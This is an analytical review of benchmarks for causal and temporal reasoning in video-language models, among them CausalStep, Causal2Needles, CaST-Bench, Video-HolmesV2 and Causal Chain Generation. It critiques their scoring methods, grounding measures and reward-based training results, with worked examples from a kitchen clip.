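The kitchen clip shows how one event can help predict another without being necessary for it. An unanswered phone suggests that nobody is near enough to turn off the tap. Suppose the sink overflows in 30% of clips with a running tap, but in 60% of those where a phone also goes unanswered. Hiding the phone call would lower the forecast of an overflow from 60% to 30%, so a plain Granger test would count the call as a cause. Yet the sink would still have overflowed if the phone hadn't rung.

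The opposite error, missing a real cause, occurs when two events are each sufficient for the outcome. Suppose a washing machine has also leaked onto the same patch of floor, and either the leak or the overflow would have been enough to make the man slip. If one is hidden, the model can still predict the slip from the other, so hiding either may change nothing, and neither looks like a cause. The necessity test makes the same error because it also removes one event at a time.

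*MECD+* partly addresses this by hiding several events at once during training. Hiding both the overflow and the leak would make the slip a surprise. But the system labels a hidden group as causal only if at least one of its members is labeled causal individually. If the annotators had applied the necessity test strictly, neither puddle would have that label, so the pair wouldn't either. VGCM also goes back to hiding one event at a time when it makes its final predictions.

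Chen and colleagues defend the general approach by saying that video is "theoretically and rigorously compliant with the conditions for Granger Causality" because it is continuous in time, deterministic and complete, and because their corrections reduce confounding.

This doesn't answer the objection, because the camera rarely captures everything. If it films the workshop lamp and fan but not the woman at the switch, the lamp going dark will help to predict that the fan is about to stop, and no correction based on neighbouring events can supply the missing switch. Determinism makes the problem worse. The more exactly each state follows from the one before, the more the wet floor already contains everything about the tap that matters for the slip, and the less hiding the tap affects the prediction of the slip. The corrections improve agreement with human labels by four points, which shows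 that they are useful but doesn't show that the conditions hold.

A better defence is that VGCM learns from human labels, so it can learn to ignore misleading changes in its predictions, such as the one caused by the phone. That's true, and it may be why the method works as well as it does, but then the causal knowledge comes from the annotators. Chen and colleagues list the dependence on labels as something for future work to overcome.

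One could also hide an event and everything that depended on it, such as both the tap and the overflow. This would be much closer to the counterfactual test, but deciding to hide the overflow and keep the phone requires already knowing the causal graph that the method is meant to discover.

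## Can video models follow a chain and point to the evidence?

Most counterfactual questions about videos concern one change and one result. Following a plot is harder because a viewer has to remember what happened in one scene while watching the next. Some benchmarks therefore ask about several linked events, and some also require *grounding*, pointing to the time span and image region of the video that support an answer. Nearly all the scores below come from models released in 2024 and 2025, so they are a poor guide to what the best current models can do. They are a better guide to what the tests measure.

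### One link at a time

*CausalStep* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides 100 videos, including cartoons, films, sports and documentaries, into segments meant to follow causally from one another. The videos average about seven minutes and nine segments, though one has 51. GPT-4o drafted 1,852 multiple-choice questions, which people then corrected. Half are descriptive, about what happens in a segment, and half are causal, about how a segment follows from the one just before it.

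The model works through a video in order and never sees ahead:

1. It watches the first segment and answers a descriptive question about it.
2. If it is right, it gets the first two segments together with its earlier answer, and has to answer a causal question about the link between them.
3. After each correct answer, it moves on by one segment and gets another causal question.
4. If it gets a causal question wrong, the chain ends and it starts a new one with the descriptive question for the same segment. If it gets a descriptive question wrong, it starts again at the next segment.

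Each question has seven wrong options, which GPT-4o wrote to match typical errors such as temporal confusion, causal misattribution and object misrecognition. If the question is why the man in the kitchen clip slipped, an option based on temporal confusion might be "he had dropped his tray", which he did only after slipping. Causal misattribution might produce "the phone startled him", and object misrecognition might produce "he stepped on a wet towel". Counting which wrong options a model picks could show whether it confuses order or cause, but the seven headline measures don't separate these errors.

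The table shows six of those measures. The seventh is a points total that gives more credit for links later in a chain.

| Measure | People | o4-mini (April 2025) | GPT-4o (November 2024) | Gemma 3 27B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos finished without an error | 79% | 51% | 39% | 29% |
| Longest chain per video, on average | 8.03 | 7.19 | 5.94 | 5.94 |
| Longest chain in any video | 46 | 30 | 23 | 20 |
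| Average restarts | 0.74 | 1.69 | 2.17 | 2.42 |
| Descriptive questions on their own | 92.0% | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.7% |
| Causal questions on their own | 76.8% | 39.8% | 29.7% | 26.3% |

Some of the published figures can't be right. For three of the weakest models, the average longest chain is longer than the longest chain in any video (5.20 against 4 for LLaVA-OneVision). An average of 8.76 segments per video also implies 776 causal questions, not 926, because the first segment of each video has no causal question.

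The meaning of the last row, which looks like the most damning result, is unclear. Li and colleagues first define it as accuracy when the model sees only the current segment, but later describe it as accuracy on an isolated pair of segments. If the model saw only the later segment, it had to guess a cause it had not been shown. In that case 39.8% is respectable, since random guessing among eight options gives 12.5%.

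### How errors add up over a chain

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *pⁿ*, so even a model that is good at single steps fails most long chains.

| Accuracy per step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 9 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 13% | 1% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 39% | 12% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 63% | 36% |
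| 99% | 97% | 95% | 91% | 82% |

Completing a nine-segment video in *CausalStep* requires nine correct answers in a row. A model that is right 93% of the time would complete 52% of such videos, and a person who is right 97% of the time would complete 76%. These completion rates are close to the real ones for o4-mini and for people. So a 28-point gap on whole videos could come from a difference of only four or five points per question. The videos vary a lot in length, which makes these per-question figures slightly too high, but whole-chain scores still magnify small differences in per-question accuracy.

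The formula fails if errors cluster, and in this test they seem to. If the restarts are a count per video, o4-mini averaged 1.69 errors per video. If those errors were spread randomly across videos, about 18% of videos would have had none, but 51% had none. For people, the same calculation predicts 48%, but the actual figure was 79%.

Some of this clustering comes from video length, since a model has far more chances to go wrong on a video with 51 segments than on one with two. But a single misunderstanding can also cause several wrong answers. A model that confuses two characters early in a film will probably get later questions about either of them wrong. Clustered errors lower average accuracy without making many more chains fail, so *pⁿ* underestimates the share of chains a model will complete. If no chain contained more than one error, *pⁿ* would overestimate that share. With nine steps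 and 90% accuracy, the share of perfect chains could be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

The model also gets help it wouldn't have when watching a film by itself, because it carries forward only correct answers and so never has to build on its own mistakes.

Every causal question is about neighbouring segments, so answering them all correctly does not show whether the model knows if the first event caused the last, as with the pan fire and the forgotten scarf.

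### Two places in a long video

In a "needle in a haystack" test, a model has to find one piece of information in a long text or video. *Two Causally Related Needles in a Video Haystack* (Li, Chao and Li, 2025) introduces a version called *Causal2Needles*, with 1,494 questions that each involve two events, a cause and its effect. The material comes from 192 narrated film summaries. A language model identified causal links in the narration, and Li and colleagues kept only those whose cause and effect were at least three events apart.

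The questions are deliberately vague. In one film, a creature kills Superman in a fight, and Metropolis later holds a memorial service for him. The question first asks what tragedy the service commemorated, then how it happened. A model could go straight to the fight if the question mentioned Superman's death, but because the question uses only the word "tragedy", the model must first use the memorial service to work out which event to look for.

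In half of the two-event questions, the model has to pick the clips that contain the two answers. The other half are four-option questions about something visible in the cause clip, such as the colour of the creature's energy blasts. In both cases, the model gets the full narration and five frames from each clip.

| Who answered | One event, not causal | One event, causal | Two events, both clips right | Two events, visual detail |
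|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Not tested | 78.2% | 79.3% | 88.2% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 56.8% | 39.2% | 11.4% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (September 2024) | 55.4% | 35.6% | 9.3% | 60.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 37.6% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B (2025) | 30.7% | 11.7% | 3.6% | 53.5% |
| Random guessing | 9.8% | 9.8% | 1.0% | 25.0% |

People do far better than models when both clips have to be right. Some of the gap comes from the models' preference for early clips. With the clips in film order, GPT-4o found the cause 39.2% of the time and the effect 16.7%. When Li and colleagues reversed the clips, it found the effect 45.4% of the time and the cause 21.2%. The table averages the models' scores over both orders, while people saw only film order.

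These figures also show that GPT-4o didn't solve the questions in the intended way. In film order it got both clips right only 9.4% of the time, so in about three-quarters of the cases where it found the cause, it missed the effect. For people, that share was about 8%. A model can easily answer without finding the effect clip, because it can read in the narration that the tragedy was Superman's death and then look only for the fight. The question still requires information from two places in the story, but the model can get one of these pieces from the text.

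The text-only check isn't very informative for the clip-picking questions, because even someone who knew exactly what happened couldn't choose the right clip without seeing the clips. Without the video, GPT-4o's accuracy on causal one-event questions fell from 39.2% to 3.8%, and Li and colleagues take such drops as evidence that the text doesn't give away the answer. The check is more useful for questions about visual details. GPT-4o scored 47.5% on these from the question alone, so it must have remembered the films or guessed well from the wording. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 29.2% that way, close to chance, so its 60.5% depends much more on the material it was given.

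The models' performance fell as the cause and effect got further apart. This could be because distant causes are weaker, so Li and colleagues checked whether people had the same trouble. People got both clips right 87.5% of the time on the 24 questions where the events were six to eight clips apart, compared with 77.3% for closer pairs.

This is a sensible check, but performance may also get worse with distance because the model has more clips to choose from. It sees all the clips from the cause to the effect plus five others, which makes about nine clips for the closest pairs and more than 25 for the furthest. Even a model that was guessing would do worse at greater distances. Using a fixed number of clips would separate the effect of distance from the effect of having more choices.

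### Pointing to the cause and the effect

In *Causal2Needles*, a model points to a whole clip. *CaST-Bench* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) requires much more detail. It uses 1,015 everyday clips, averaging about 14 seconds, in which several people are doing different things. In one, a child on a balance bike stops moving. The answer key lists two pieces of evidence: an adult crouches down and does something to the child's shoe, and the child stays still. Each piece has a start time, an end time, a short description and a box around the relevant person for every second.

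For each of the 2,066 questions, the model must produce evidence in the same form and then choose one of six options. One wrong option sounds likely to someone who has read only the question, and another uses something irrelevant in the clip. The other three each change one detail of the correct answer or of one of those two wrong options.

These chains are short, with an average of 2.36 pieces of evidence per question, so a typical chain is little more than one cause and one effect. Some aren't causal chains. One question is about how skilled a cameraman is, and the evidence is that he has a professional camera and that someone joins him with a light diffuser. These are good clues to his skill, but they didn't cause it.

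Gemini 2.5 Pro did much of the work of writing the questions and evidence, from descriptions that people had corrected. Zhang and colleagues then filtered the questions in three steps:

1. A language model tried to answer each question without the video. If it succeeded, they discarded the question.
2. They blacked out the boxes around all the evidence, and around the person whom the question was about, and showed the rest of the video to a vision-language model. It could reply "Unable to determine". If it still chose the right answer, they discarded the question.
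3. People checked the question, the answer and the evidence.

Only about 40% of the original questions survived.

If a model can still answer in the second step, with the evidence hidden, then the answer key is missing some evidence, or the background or wording gives the answer away. Any of these problems is a good reason to drop the question, and few video benchmarks check for them.

The filter can't show that each piece of evidence was necessary, because it hides all the evidence at once. Blacking out the person the question asks about may be enough to make it unanswerable. If a black rectangle covers the child and the bike, a model can't tell who stopped, whether or not the adult's crouching contributed to the stop. As with the hidden events in *MECD*, evidence such as the cameraman's expensive camera can also help a model answer without being necessary for the outcome. Hiding one piece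 at a time would at least show which pieces matter to the answer.

### Right answers with the wrong boxes

The models in this table all date from 2025. The last two columns measure how well a model's evidence overlaps with the answer key.

| Who answered | Correct | Correct and well grounded | Overlap in time | Overlap in time and space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.89% | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
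| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.34% | 7.60% | 21.53% | 2.46% |
| GPT-5 | 46.32% | 12.68% | 26.61% | 4.31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.60% | 9.97% | 27.63% | 3.52% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 45.30% | 2.76% | 11.21% | 0.93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no video | 23.14% | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Random guessing | 16.67% | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the most correct answers, but only about 15% of them came with good evidence. For GPT-5 the share was 27%.

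Suppose the adult crouches from second 1 to second 8 and the model's answer is second 3 to second 10. The two spans share 5 seconds and together cover 9, so the overlap in time is 5/9, or 0.56. The overlap between boxes is calculated the same way, with areas instead of seconds. Zhang and colleagues multiply the two numbers for each person or object in the answer key, count any that the model missed as zero, and take the average. An answer is well grounded if the result is at least 0.1.

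This threshold is harder to meet than it sounds because small errors multiply. If a box is the right size but is off by half its width and half its height, the overlap is only 1/7. Multiplying this by 0.56 gives 0.08, which fails, even though the model probably located the right person.

Zhang and colleagues call a correct answer with poor grounding "spurious" and conclude that models struggle because they can't build precise causal chains. I don't think the low grounding scores support this. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 23% without the video and 50% with it, so the video added about 27 points. Well-grounded answers account for at most 7.6 of those. So on roughly a fifth of all questions, the model must have got something useful from the video but still failed to box it properly.

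The scores are also low compared with a very crude strategy, which is to ignore the question and draw a box around the whole picture for the whole clip. The average piece of evidence lasts 5.65 of the clip's 13.68 seconds and covers 8.3% of the picture, so this strategy would have an overlap of roughly 41% in time and 3.4% in time and space. It would beat every model in the table on time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on both measures.

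Gemini understood half the clips but scored worse on location than a program that points at everything. This is more likely due to trouble writing down coordinates than to a poor sense of where things happen. Some models clearly have this trouble. InternVL-2.5, for example, copied the placeholder text from the instructions instead of filling in numbers. The problem also affects the score for time, because a piece of evidence counts only if its box touches the right object. If a model names the right seconds but its box misses the object, it gets zero for both time and location.

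### What happens when the model gets the evidence

Zhang and colleagues got a better idea of where the models go wrong by running an ablation, in which researchers change one part of the set-up and compare the scores. They had four models answer in three ways: directly, after producing their own evidence, and after reading the correct evidence.

| Model (all 2025) | Direct answer | With its own evidence | With the correct evidence |
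|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.0% | 50.3% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5 | 43.9% | 46.3% | 71.9% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 38.1% | 39.6% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.9% | 41.1% | 59.7% |

Requiring the models to draw boxes raised their scores slightly, though for Qwen2.5-VL-7B the gain was about four questions. Giving them the correct evidence raised scores by another 19 to 26 points. So the models can often work out the answer once they have the relevant facts, and their weakness seems to be in finding those facts.

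The gain from giving models the correct evidence combines help with finding the right moment, recognising what happens in it, and knowing that it matters. The experiment can't separate these because the evidence includes a description in words as well as times and boxes. A language model removed any statement that revealed the answer, but a plain description can still make the answer easy to infer. Someone who reads that an adult is crouching by the child and handling the child's shoe hardly needs the video to say why the bike stopped. Giving the models only the times and boxes would test whether they can see what is there once they know where to look. A separate test of whether they can pick out the cause could use a list of accurate descriptions, most of them irrelevant.

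That last ability is surely part of causal understanding, and at least one model has been shown to lack it in at least one case. When asked how customers in a shop know where to line up, Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed to arrows on the floor. The arrows are there, but they mark product sections, and the customers were joining a queue that had already formed. The answer would still have been wrong if the model had drawn a perfect box around the arrows. How well a model grounds its answer therefore neither proves nor disproves that it reasons well about causes.

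Counterfactual questions were the hardest type for all four models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 34.54% on them and 56.83% on questions that asked for an explanation. Wrong options that closely resemble the correct one may be part of the reason. One question asks what would have happened if a pedestrian hadn't looked ahead. The correct option is that the person would have walked into the path of "the moving car", and one wrong option is nearly identical but says "the silver car". According to the evidence, the silver car was also moving, but not where the pedestrian was heading, so a model could identify the danger and still pick the wrong car.

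### Causes in films and series

*Video-HolmesV2* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the 2025 test on short suspense films to 784 films and episodes averaging 43 minutes. The benchmark appeared in September 2026, but the models tested are older. Some of its 4,000 questions span most of a film. In one question, a detective's account of a death turns out to be wrong because the victim was drunk. The viewer sees her drinking champagne early on and hears the blood test result nearly an hour later.

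The questions come in many types, including the order of events and "causal dependency" between events.

| Model | Temporal questions | Causal dependency | All reasoning questions | Evidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 70.6% | 68.8% | 73.1% | 35.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 64.9% | 60.5% | 65.2% | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (2025) | 48.4% | 52.8% | 55.1% | 8.5 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 46.7% | 39.5% | 46.4% | Not reported |
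| Qwen3-VL-4B (2025) | 33.3% | 14.2% | 27.0% | Not reported |

Causal dependency was the hardest of the 16 kinds of reasoning question for both Gemini models, but only slightly. The larger Qwen model did better on causal questions than on temporal ones. As in the earlier suspense test, the questions in the two columns concern different events, so small differences between them don't mean much, but the drop for Qwen3-VL-4B is large enough to take seriously.

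Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from about 83% on videos of 10 to 20 minutes to 66% on those longer than an hour. Some models are given too little of the video. GPT-4o received at most 50 frames, or about one every 52 seconds for an average video. When Wei and colleagues gave a version of Qwen2.5 256 frames instead of 32, its score on causal dependency rose from 28.5% to 34.5%.

The way the test was built also suggests that much of the difficulty is in finding the right part of the film. Newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, checked the questions using only the segment with the evidence, which was never longer than ten minutes. Most questions stayed in the test only if a majority of these models agreed on the answer and on where the evidence was. This makes the answer key more reliable, but it also favours questions that such models can already answer when given the right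 segment.

More reasoning doesn't reliably make up for what a model missed. *Video-FLAIR* (Kulkarni and Fazli, 2026) tested several small models on the 2025 suspense films. Three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that always reason at length scored between 40.7% and 42.9%, slightly below the original model's 43.2%. Kulkarni and Fazli think these models rely on an early clue and build a long argument around it. The effect of reasoning depends on the model, though. A similar model based on Qwen3-VL-8B gained a little, from 46.8% to 48.2%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gained much more on the same films.

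Wei and colleagues avoid most of the trouble with boxes by asking the model for a time span and a description of what can be seen or heard in it. Half of the evidence score depends on how well the time span fits, and half on whether a language model judges that the description matches the answer key. Its judgments agreed with those of human experts about 90% of the time.

Their combined score is 0.6*A* + 0.4*AE*, where *A* is accuracy and *E* is the evidence score, both as fractions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.2%. The abstract's claim that even strong models stay below 60% accuracy must refer to this combined score, because Gemini answered 73.2% of all the questions correctly. A correct answer with evidence that scores zero still gets 60% of the marks, so the penalty for guessing is milder than the paper suggests.

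In *CaST-Bench*, Qwen3-VL-235B's low evidence score is more worrying than the low box scores. In a published example from a crime drama, it chose the right answer but cited a place where someone had dumped a body and the sound of police sirens, neither of which is in the video. Wei and colleagues think it reproduced the plot of the series from its training data. On another question, Gemini 2.5 Pro found accurate evidence but chose the wrong answer because it overlooked that the question was only about a dispute at dinner.

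## Asking a model to write the missing events

A multiple-choice question about a cause already contains the right answer, and a model may find it by eliminating the other options. *From Cause to Effect* (Ghermi, Kalogeiton and Laptev, 2026) removes the options in a task called Causal Chain Generation. A model gets a video, a start event and an end event, and has to write the events that connect the two. In one example, the video starts with a selfie and ends with a hiking stick hitting a groundhog.

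In the kitchen clip, the start event could be the man leaving the tap on and the end event the tray falling. A good answer would be that the sink overflows, the man comes back with a tray, and he slips on the wet floor. Each sentence should describe a single action or change of state and make its role in the story clear, so "the detective retrieves the evidence" is better than "a man picks up an object".

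### Leaving events out

The answer should also be minimal, meaning the smallest set of events that explains how the start led to the end, so it should leave out the unanswered phone.

This is the main difference from *dense video captioning*, in which a system describes everything notable in a video. *SODA* (Fujita, Hirao and colleagues, 2020) examined two captioning systems that averaged 228 and 97 captions per video, where people had written three or four. A list that long may well include every cause, but it doesn't show which events are the causes.

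In practice, Causal Chain Generation hardly tests minimality, because the prompt specifies exactly how many events to write. If it specifies five for the kitchen clip, including the start and the end, the model has to fill in three. It still has to choose the right three, but it doesn't have to decide when the explanation is complete.

Models don't always choose a reasonable number of events to write. In *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2025) had nine language models write chains between causes and effects from online debates, such as CO₂ emissions and ocean acidification. The models were given no video and no set length. Eight of them averaged between about four and five and a half links per chain, but the ninth, Phi 4-mini, once wrote a chain with 523 links.

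### Where the reference chains come from

The two test sets are SF20K-CC, with 205 chains from 20 silent short films, and CMD-CC, with 1,031 chains from 471 movie clips of about two minutes each. Chains average 7.67 events and 97 seconds in the silent films, and 6.17 events and 69 seconds in the movie clips.

Silent films have no dialogue that could give away the plot, and models are less likely to know obscure films from their training data. *Long Story Short* (Ghermi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the source of the silent films, had language models answer questions about films from the title alone. The best result was 79.2% on mainstream movies and 24.0% on amateur short films. The protection isn't complete, because one of the 20 silent films is *Paperman*, which Disney released alongside *Wreck-It Ralph* in 2012.

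The reference chains start from *audio description*, the spoken narration that tells blind viewers what is on screen. The movie clips already had it, and annotators wrote it for the silent films. GPT-5 drafted a causal graph from the descriptions, and Ghermi and colleagues reviewed the graph and extracted the chains from it.

The movie clips' descriptions come from *AutoAD III* (2024), which explains that this narration has to fit into the gaps between speech and complement the soundtrack. If a character storms out because of an insult, the description may mention only the storming out. A model that included the insult would then explain the exit better than the reference chain does, but could score lower for it.

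### Matching the written events in order

The first of the two scores, SODA-Embedding, adapts the one that Fujita and colleagues designed for captions. It measures how closely the model's chain resembles the reference chain:

1. A text model turns every sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Comparing these lists gives a similarity for each pair of written and reference events, with 1 for a perfect match.
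2. A program pairs written events with reference events so that the total similarity, *T*, is as high as possible. Each event can have only one partner, the pairs must be in the same order in both chains, and the program may leave events unpaired.
3. If the written chain has *m* events and the reference has *n*, precision is *T*/*m* and recall is *T*/*n*. The score is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to 2*T*/(*m* + *n*), multiplied by 100.

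Suppose a model writes the three missing events of the kitchen clip in its own words, with these invented similarities:

| Written event | Reference: the sink overflows | Reference: the man comes back | Reference: he slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water pours over the edge of the sink | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| The man returns with a tray | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| He loses his footing on the wet floor | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

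The next table shows what happens when the model writes the same three events in a different order.

| Order in the written chain | Best pairing | *T* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overflow, return, slip | Every event with its match | 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 2.6 | 87 |
| Return, overflow, slip | Return and slip with their matches, overflow unpaired | 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 | 57 |
| Slip, return, overflow | Slip with overflow, return with return, overflow with slip | 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.9 | 63 |

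The second row has a chronological error but not a causal one. The overflow didn't bring the man back, and his return didn't make the sink overflow, so either could have come first. In the third row, the man slips before there is any water on the floor, yet this chain scores higher than the second. With the other numbers unchanged, that happens whenever the similarity between the overflow and the slip is above 0.4, which is plausible for two sentences about water in a kitchen.

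In a check by Ghermi and colleagues, swapping two events lowered the score in only 71.9% of cases, although they describe the score as strict on ordering errors.

The score could in principle penalise padding. If the model added the phone call as a fourth event, the score in the first row would fall from 87 to 74 (5.2/7). But when a model writes the number of events it is told to write, *m* = *n* and the score is *T*/*n*, the average similarity per event.

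Even unrelated sentences have some similarity, so a useless answer scores well above zero. On movie clips, reference chains assigned to the wrong questions scored 35.6. A model that scores 55 is therefore only about 30% of the way from that baseline to a perfect score.

For each of 256 pairs of model-written chains, Ghermi and colleagues also had three people look at a reference chain and choose the better of the two. The score agreed with their choice 79.2% of the time, compared with 66.1% for a version that matches words instead of meanings. This is good evidence that the score measures resemblance to the reference, but it doesn't show that the reference has the causes right.

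### Questions for a reader that hasn't seen the video

In one silent film, a rescue worker's skis hit a helicopter's propellers, and the helicopter falls from the mountain. GPT-4.1-mini missed the collision and wrote that the helicopter took off and approached the mountain. This sounds like part of the same story but doesn't explain why the helicopter crashed.

The second score, Causal-QA, is meant to catch such gaps. A fixed small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, reads the written chain without the video and answers multiple-choice questions about what happened between the start and the end. The score is the share of questions it answers correctly.

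Another language model wrote the questions from the reference chains. Each has five options, one of which is that the chain doesn't contain the answer. A question stayed in the test only if the reader passed three checks:

- It answered correctly when it had the full reference chain.
- It failed to answer correctly when it had no chain.
- It also failed when it had only the start and end events.

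Given these checks, the reference chains should score close to 100, because the reader has already answered every question from them. An empty chain should score close to zero, rather than the 20% that random guessing among five options would give.

The last check also removes questions about predictable causes. It would probably remove "What made the floor slippery?" for the kitchen clip, because the start event mentions a running tap. The answers to the remaining questions are harder to guess, but the questions cover a less typical sample of causes.

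Two people who read the reference chains answered 94.2% of a sample of 150 questions correctly, which shows that the questions are clear. But nobody has measured how a person would score on the task itself, which is to watch the film and write the chain. Such a person might explain the events well and still leave out a detail needed to answer a question, so a Causal-QA score of 25 may be better than it looks.

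*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approach for image captions but adds a comparison. Models answer the questions with the image in view, and then a reader that has only the models' captions answers them. Even for strong proprietary models, the score fell by 9% to 16% with captions alone. The models' own answers show what they can recognise, and the drop shows how much of that they left out of their captions. Ghermi and colleagues don't report a similar comparison, so when a chain lacks the skis hitting the propellers, the model may have missed the collision or recognised it but left it out.

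### Results with and without the video

The table shows both scores for each test set. The first three rows are baselines without any video.

| Who or what wrote the chain | Movie clips: SODA-Embedding | Movie clips: Causal-QA | Silent films: SODA-Embedding | Silent films: Causal-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference chains from other questions | 35.6 | 13.0 | 36.5 | 2.4 |
| Language model, start and end events only | 45.6 | 7.5 | 45.8 | 11.6 |
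| Language model, with subtitles | 52.9 | 20.8 | 45.0 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.6 | 21.5 | 52.7 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning first | 40.3 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 21.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 47.9 | 29.5 | 52.7 | 23.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (2026) | 61.6 | 26.4 | 56.0 | 22.6 |

On movie clips, Qwen3.5-9B with the video and subtitles scored just 0.7 points higher on Causal-QA than a language model given only the subtitles, a difference of about 14 questions out of 2,001. When Ghermi and colleagues took away Qwen's subtitles, its score fell by 4.2 points to about 17, still well above the 7.5 for a model given only the start and end events. So the frames do help, but the frames and the subtitles seem to provide much of the same information.

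Subtitles may also help a model write the missing events from prior knowledge of the plot rather than from the clip. The clips come from commercial movies, and a few lines of dialogue could be enough for a model to recognise the film.

The silent films are a better test of what a model gets from the video. On these films, Qwen3.5-9B scored 16.5 on Causal-QA with the video and 11.6 without it. The gain of about 26 questions out of 537 is small but probably real.

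GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did better, with Causal-QA scores about twice the text-only baseline on silent films. They received 32 frames from the part of the video around the chain, while the open models received the whole video at one frame per second. This difference probably doesn't explain their lead, because Qwen3.5-9B scored about the same with either input. Both proprietary models are the lighter, cheaper members of their families, and Ghermi and colleagues tested no larger ones, so we can infer little from these results about what the strongest current models can do.

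The two scores often rank models differently. On movie clips, GPT-5.4-mini has the highest Causal-QA score in the table, but its SODA-Embedding score is lower than that of the language model given only subtitles. Reasoning at length raised Qwen3.5-9B's Causal-QA score but lowered its SODA-Embedding score by 14 points. Ghermi and colleagues attribute the drop to wordy answers that drift from the reference. Extra detail could cause both changes, since it gives the reader more information but makes each sentence less like the short one in the reference chain.

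Details seem to matter a lot for Causal-QA. Going from 32 to 256 frames raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by 6.1 points on movie clips and 4.6 on silent films, which makes sense if the answer often depends on a brief action such as the skis hitting the propellers. Having the model describe the video first and write the chain from that description lowered its score on movie clips from 21.5 to 8.5, whereas describing the clips first had helped in Sarkar and Etemad's test with shuffled clips. A rough description is enough to put the steps of a recipe in order, but it may leave out the fact that explains a crash.

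The length of the chain made almost no difference on movie clips. This makes some sense, because each question concerns a detail, and the reader can answer it even if the rest of the chain is wrong.

### Training a model on the scores

Ghermi and colleagues then used the scores as rewards to train Qwen3.5-9B with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each training example, the model writes several chains, a program scores them, and training makes the chains that score above the group's average more likely. All the training examples came from movie clips. Every version also included a reward for the right file format.

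| Reward, besides format | Movie clips: SODA-Embedding | Movie clips: Causal-QA | Silent films: SODA-Embedding | Silent films: Causal-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.6 | 21.5 | 52.7 | 16.5 |
| None | 55.4 | 17.7 | 53.9 | 12.9 |
| SODA-Embedding | 60.1 | 26.8 | 58.8 | 17.7 |
| Causal-QA | 57.0 | 37.8 | 54.9 | 26.0 |
| Both | 58.9 | 32.2 | 57.2 | 24.9 |

Rewarding one score mainly raised that score. On movie clips, the Causal-QA reward raised Causal-QA by 16.3 points but SODA-Embedding by only 2.4. The SODA-Embedding reward had a larger effect on the other score there, raising Causal-QA by 5.3 points, but on silent films it raised Causal-QA by only 1.2.

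The results suggest that each score largely measures something specific to it, such as whether the model phrases events the way the reference does or includes the kind of detail the questions cover. If both scores measured causal understanding well, training on either should have improved both by a lot.

The same small reader determined both the rewards and the test scores, so the model may have learned to write for that reader. To check, Ghermi and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna, which was not used in training, rate chains from 0 to 5. They tested a version trained first to imitate reference chains and then on both rewards. On movie clips, the version's rating rose from 2.59 to 2.83 after the imitation stage and to 2.92 after the rewards. On silent films, it rose from 2.41 to 2.55 and then to 2.58.

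So most of the improvement in the outside judge's ratings came from imitation, and the rewards added very little on silent films. The published ratings don't cover the version with the most impressive result, which reached 37.8 on Causal-QA. That version's score on silent films rose from 16.5 to 26.0. This shows that what it learned carries over to a different kind of film, but not that another reader would find its chains more informative.

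### Does each event lead to the next?

Neither score measures whether the model gets the causal links between the written events right. A model that writes "the sink overflows, the man comes back, he slips" gets full marks even if it wrongly treats the overflow as the reason he came back. The answer is only a sequence of events, so it can't show which event caused which, or that the slip had two causes, the overflow and the man's return.

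There is also no direct test that each event in the reference chain was necessary for the outcome. Under the published instructions, the language model was to keep only events that were "essential parts of the causal sequence", and people checked its work. But a careful reviewer could easily leave in an unnecessary event, like the dog's refusal to bark in the donkey story, because the chain makes little sense without it.

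The problem also arises with models that generate videos. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) reports that a generated video can include most of the expected events but omit the one that should trigger them, or can show an object reacting to a blow that never touches it. An evaluation therefore has to check how the events are connected as well as whether they appear.

One option is to ask about each link separately. Allein and colleagues split their models' chains into pairs of neighbouring events and asked the same models whether the first event in each pair caused the second. The models usually answered yes, but Allein and colleagues attribute these answers mainly to learned associations between the events rather than to causal reasoning. In any case, a model's yes to a link it generated itself is weak evidence that the link is causal.

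Another option is to train a separate judge. In *ChainReaction!*, Parmar, Peh and Fernando (2025) built a system that writes a causal chain from a video and then uses it to answer a question. To assess the chains, they trained a language model to tell correct chains from damaged ones, made by removing, reversing or shuffling events or swapping the people involved. Such a judge doesn't need a reference chain, but it can't tell whether a coherent chain is true of the video. In one silent film, a driver looking for his cigarettes nearly hits another car, brakes hard and is sick. GPT-4.1-mini wrote that he found the cigarettes, lit one, and then a tyre burst. A burst tyre might also make a driver brake hard, so a judge that reads only the text could accept this chain.

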